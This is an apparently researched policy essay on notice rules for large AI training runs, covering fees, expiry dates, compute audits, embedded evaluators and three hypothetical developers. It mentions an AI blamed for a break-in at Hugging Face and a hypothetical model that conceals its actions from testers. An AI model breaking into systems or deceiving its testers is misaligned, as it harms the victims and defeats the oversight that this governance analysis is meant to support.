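None of the eight confirms a pause, which takes someone who can observe the chips. The lock-out and the deposit make safety withdrawals harder.

### Facts that a bluffer would have to invent

Erben and colleagues propose that developers give notice when they commit chips, so a start-up with no chips would have nothing to file. The authority should also ask how much it would cost to cancel the commitment. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million, so a run of 3 × 10^25 would need about $21 million of computing. A start-up that reserved this computing as a bluff would lose about $2.1 million if it could cancel for a 10 per cent fee, or the full $21 million if the contract allowed no refund.

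Requiring proof that chips are assigned to a run works less well against rich companies. A developer that owns 100,000 chips can assign them to a run one day and take them back the next, at almost no cost. The authority should therefore also ask for evidence that takes weeks to produce, such as the results of scaling experiments. The main side effect is that notice given this late gives the authority little warning.

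Much of the evidence is less secret than companies might suggest. Erben and colleagues cite Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama models as an example of the documentation they mean, although it left out the training timeline and some details of the data. A harder problem is that a company can write one set of documents for officials and work from another. Thezvi makes this complaint about Anthropic, which wrote a compliance framework for California's law alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Officials would do better to ask for dated working records, such as order confirmations, cluster schedules and experiment logs, than for a specially written plan.

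A signature makes a named executive answerable for those records, but not for carrying out the plan. Texas relied on notarised statements in its data-centre queue, and the FRONTIER Act would penalise knowingly inaccurate statements in a developer's report. An executive could also certify every quarter that the company has listed all its large runs, so a missing notice would make the certification false. Lawyers would respond with vaguer wording, so the form should require numbers and dates and leave little room for prose.

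### Notices that run out

An expiry date puts very little burden on an honest developer. If a notice expires 30 days after the stated start date, a developer that gives 1 September and has not started by 1 October must file again with new records. After two lapses, officials would have good reason to ask for a meeting before they book any testers. The developer should also correct its compute estimate if it changes by more than, say, 30 per cent, the margin the European Commission already allows. The Commerce Department's abandoned quarterly reports would have worked similarly.

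Expiry dates are useless if a developer can write, "We may train a model using between 10^25 and 10^27 operations at some time in 2027." A ban on such blanket notices, modelled on the American ban on rolling layoff warnings, would require a separate notice for each run, with a size range no wider than a factor of two. Requiring a narrower range would be unreasonable because two sound methods of estimating compute can differ by a factor of two. Developers who are genuinely undecided between two designs could file a notice for each and mark them as alternatives, as Texas requires of companies that seek the same electricity in several places.

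A lock-out would do more harm than good. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A six-month lock-out like the one in British takeovers would have kept the later model off the market until about March, and OpenAI's managers would have known this when they decided whether to shelve the earlier one. A milder version could work, in which a developer that let two notices lapse would keep the right to train and release but go to the back of the queue for government testers.

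### Fees, deposits and waiting periods

A fee suits training runs and releases better than a deposit, because a deposit would give the developer a reason to finish and a fee would leave it no worse off if it stopped. A deposit still suits a promise to pause. A fee of 1 per cent of the estimated computing cost would be $210,000 for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, and a large company that expected to gain $50 million from a rival's hesitation would pay it. Deterring that company would take a fee of more than $50 million, which few legislators would support and no small developer could afford. In practice, the fee would mainly pay for the checks.

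A minimum wait before release prevents surprise releases and gives officials time to test, but it does not deter empty notices. Senator Warner's bill would set the wait at 21 days. In comments on a framework for mandatory federal evaluation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the evaluator could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind only to the extent that the agency had the staff to keep up with every new model.

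Other proposals are stricter. Amodei wants government to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest a much longer wait, perhaps nine months from the end of training, before companies may use a model for AI research.

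A wait between notice and the start of training could be costly. The hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips needs 29 days for 10^25 operations, so leaving it idle for 30 days would waste about $7 million, as much as the run itself costs. The developer could use the chips for other work during the wait, but it would still have reason to date its commitment as early as possible. A wait before release would waste less computing, since the chips move on to the next job, but the developer would lose sales.

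American companies object that a wait would help Chinese rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doubts this for model releases. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. Delaying American releases by another six months would also delay much of what Chinese developers learn from. The argument is weaker for anything they obtain by other means, such as theft.

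### Checking the numbers

An authority can check computing more easily than most parts of AI development. United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons: officials can measure it, and only a few companies have enough of it. The cheapest check is to calculate the size of a run in more than one way. Besides the estimate from the chips, a common rule of thumb for language models gives an independent one from the design:

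operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of pieces of text in training

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 4 trillion words or parts of words takes about 9.6 × 10^24 operations. If a developer claims to have used 10,000 chips for 29 days, that gives 10^25 operations, which fits. Erben and colleagues would accept a factor of two between the two figures, but would treat a factor of more than ten as evidence of a breach. If each chip draws one kilowatt, cooling included, the run uses about 7 gigawatt-hours, which an official can compare with the electricity meter.

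Erben and colleagues admit that these comparisons cannot detect fraud by a developer that supplies a consistent set of false figures. To detect it, the authority needs records from someone else. Cloud companies already know how many chips each customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected, because they bill for them. These records give an upper limit on the size of a run, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work. They are less useful when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, as at Google. About three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission might have trouble demanding their records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud company for the data as proof of compliance. A developer that announced a run without reserving any chips could not get this proof.

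Finding an undeclared run is harder. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and could map large clusters from chip sales, public announcements and satellite images. Employees may also report a hidden run, and an EU directive already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Once a model is on sale, an expert can roughly estimate its training compute from its test scores, although the estimate will be too high if the company has better algorithms.

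A developer can evade some of these checks by splitting a run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says a cloud company can spot a run split across its own data centres relatively easily, because it can see all of them. If the run is split across several cloud companies, they would need a secure way to pool information, and sharing customers' training plans could raise competition concerns. The companies could avoid most of this difficulty by reporting to an authority that adds up their figures.

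For each continuously trained model, the authority could ask for a running total of operations and a yearly forecast instead of a start window. A developer that adds 10^24 operations a month to the same model has no start date to report, but the model's total reaches 10^25 after ten months.

### Checking what the chips are doing

To confirm a pause, officials need to know whether chips are training a model or serving customers. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to tell the two apart using readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, without seeing the model or its data. Accuracy was much lower for the best-disguised cases, and the result holds only if the operator cannot tamper with the readings. Preventing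 tampering would require protection built into the chips.

Even at 98.2 per cent accuracy, people would still have to check the program's results. If officials monitored 1,000 clusters, ten of which were training in secret, and the program was equally likely to misjudge either kind, it would flag nearly all ten along with about 18 innocent ones. Because most of the flagged clusters would be innocent, a flag would be a good reason to send an inspector but a poor basis for a fine.

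Lifland and colleagues offer a version of a pause that is easier to check. During the pause, a company would have to use all its computing power to serve customers, so auditors could treat any other use as a breach without having to judge which experiments were harmless.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The most demanding audits, with surprise visits, tests that destroy sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates inspection, which can catch forbidden work while it is running, from later audits of declared runs, which catch false declarations. A notice rule mostly needs the audits. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors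 with access to digital records and sites could make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide, but this holds only for data centres the inspectors know about.

### Evaluators inside companies

A model that a company never releases may escape every check that relies on the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise from internal use, long before release. Its example is the break-in at the AI start-up Hugging Face that OpenAI attributed to its own AI in July 2026. Tests of the final version could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which itself evaluates models, proposes that outside experts, called embedded evaluators, work inside companies with the same access as employees.

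Such people could also settle the questions that a notice leaves open, because they could see the original start date, the day the chips moved and the test results that came before a cancellation. In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to six researchers from METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, they received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

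After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. No outsider could have calculated that figure. Checking a training schedule should be easier, but METR's agreement covers risks, incidents and safety practices, so confirming the dates in a notice would have to be added.

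The arrangement has serious limits. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors give less access than the company had promised, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

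Evaluators can also be less independent when developers pay them or control what they publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with such business ties should do the work. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reports that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic disputed that description of its talks and said that evaluators it already knew decided for themselves what to publish. METR (2026) disclosed that its June report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

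A notice rule should give evaluators a legal right to the records and have the authority choose and pay them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes part of the way by proposing that governments and industry set standards for independent evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. Ten notices a year at $210,000 each would raise $2.1 million, enough for a small team but one much smaller than a bank's.

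### Letting developers stop

Lawmakers who insist on a deposit will probably add a refund for developers that stop for safety reasons. The refund would have to depend on evidence, but a company can find a flaw in almost any model if it looks hard enough. A developer could cancel a model that was merely disappointing, then search for a danger to get its deposit back. Evaluators could compare the dates of the test and the decision, but they would often still have to judge the developer's motives.

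The same requirement would also hurt honest developers. Anthropic said that no incident lay behind its delay, so it would have had no alarming test result to submit, and neither would a developer that stopped because its staff were uneasy. Even uncertainty about the refund would weaken the exemption. With a deposit of 3, as in the game between Alder and Birch, and an 80 per cent chance of a refund, stopping costs a developer 0.6 on average, so it still has a reason to release any model whose flaws would cost it less than that.

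If the only fee is charged at filing, there is no need to judge a developer's excuse for not following through, since the developer has no reason to invent one. But a rich company can pay to file as many empty notices as it likes, and other companies might understate the size of a run to stay below the threshold and avoid the fee. Evidence requirements and audits have to address both problems.

Confidential withdrawal removes a different penalty, the embarrassment of cancelling in public. A developer whose model deceives testers can tell the authority without telling its customers. But a company that had publicised a coming run could secretly drop it while rivals were still holding back, unless the authority published withdrawals of publicised notices. The authority could also send other developers a technical warning without naming the source, though with so few companies they would often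 guess who it was. A listed company may also have to tell its investors about the cancellation.

Publicity about a delay does not always hurt a company. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day Amodei published his essay about the delay, although index funds were also buying that day. If investors come to reward safety delays, companies will have a reason to present delays they would have needed anyway as safety delays. That is another argument for keeping the charge the same whatever reason a company gives.

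### A sample rule and three developers

The following rule combines the devices that survive these objections. The figures are illustrative.

1. A developer notifies the authority once it has committed chips to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and before training starts. The total includes all work on that model by affiliates and contractors.
2. The notice gives a size within a factor of two and a 30-day start window. The developer attaches chip records and experimental results, and an executive certifies them.
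3. The notice lapses if training does not start in the window. The developer reports a start, a stop or a withdrawal within five working days.
4. The developer pays 1 per cent of the computing cost on filing. It gets no refund, owes nothing for stopping, and can restart within a year without paying again.
5. The authority gets access to the model 30 days before release or wide internal use.
6. Notices are confidential, but the authority publishes the withdrawal or lapse of any notice that the developer has publicised.
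7. Cloud companies report every customer that uses more than 10^24 operations a year. False statements and unreported runs cost up to 3 per cent of turnover or $10 million, whichever is higher, and the executive is personally liable for lies.

Cedar is a start-up with no chips that wants to impress investors. It cannot file an honest notice, and officials could expose a forged chip reservation by calling the cloud company. The minimum fine matters here because Cedar has almost no sales, so 3 per cent of its turnover would be almost nothing. Cedar could still tell a newspaper that it plans a huge run and file nothing, and then only securities law could be used against it. But if it says that it has notified the authority, officials can deny it. If Cedar had more money, it could rent chips, start the run and stop after two days. The rule would not punish this, but Cedar would lose $21 million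 if the rental contract allowed no refund.

Dogwood, a careful developer, notifies the authority of a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, pays $210,000 and starts on 1 March. On day 40 of a planned 87, after about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, its testers find that the model conceals what it has done. Dogwood stops the run, reports the reason within five working days and uses the chips for other work. The rule doesn't make continuing cheaper than stopping, and Dogwood can repair the training method and start again in June without paying a second fee. It would have paid the same if it had stopped on a hunch or because the model was unimpressive.

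Elm trains one model in three parts with three cloud companies, using 4.5 × 10^24 operations at each, and files no notice. No single part reaches the threshold, but all three cloud companies report Elm as a large customer. The authority adds up the parts, gets 1.35 × 10^25 operations, and asks Elm for an explanation. If one of the three companies is in a country that does not share its records, the authority sees only 9 × 10^24 and has no reason to ask. It may then learn of the run from an employee, or from the model's test scores after release. If Elm uses the model only internally, the authority may never find out.

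Elm's case also shows a gap in the drafting, because Elm never files and so none of its executives signs anything. Requiring an annual certificate from every customer that the cloud companies report would fix that, but it would mean more paperwork for companies that have trained nothing large.

### Objections

The paperwork could overwhelm the authority before it overwhelmed developers. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues of how many models would pass 10^25 operations by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. A small office could read every file if there were 25, but almost none of them if there were 2,007. Raising the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 largest models would keep the work manageable and spare most smaller companies. Developers above that threshold would already have the evidence, because they need it to plan the run.

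The risk of exposing trade secrets is a stronger objection. Start dates and cluster sizes are useful to rivals, and an evaluator may later work for a rival. The companies have discussed having employees accompany embedded evaluators and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once, according to The Indian Express. Inspectors could also read the most sensitive records on the company's premises without taking copies.

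For dates, a developer could reveal even less. It could file a cryptographic fingerprint of its internal schedule, which is a short code computed from the document. Nobody can work back from the code to the schedule, but if the company later publishes the schedule, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the document hasn't changed. If Anthropic had filed one in September 2026, it could have proved that its schedule already included the November date. A dishonest company could file fingerprints of ten different schedules and later publish only the one that suited it, so the authority would have to limit each developer to one current schedule and keep the replaced ones on record.

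Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports. He was attacking Amodei's proposals, but the complaint applies to any notice rule. Fees scaled to the size of the run and a high threshold answer part of it, but a company with its own chips can still show commitment more cheaply than one that rents them. The authority could narrow this gap by accepting conditional contracts from smaller developers that have finished their experiments, though some bluffers would get through.

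Le Pogam also calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, since nobody has explained how to control the officials themselves. The sample rule limits this danger by giving officials no power to forbid a run or a release. They can ask questions, inspect records and seek fines for false statements. But this also means the authority could not stop Dogwood's managers if they overruled their testers and released the model after 30 days.
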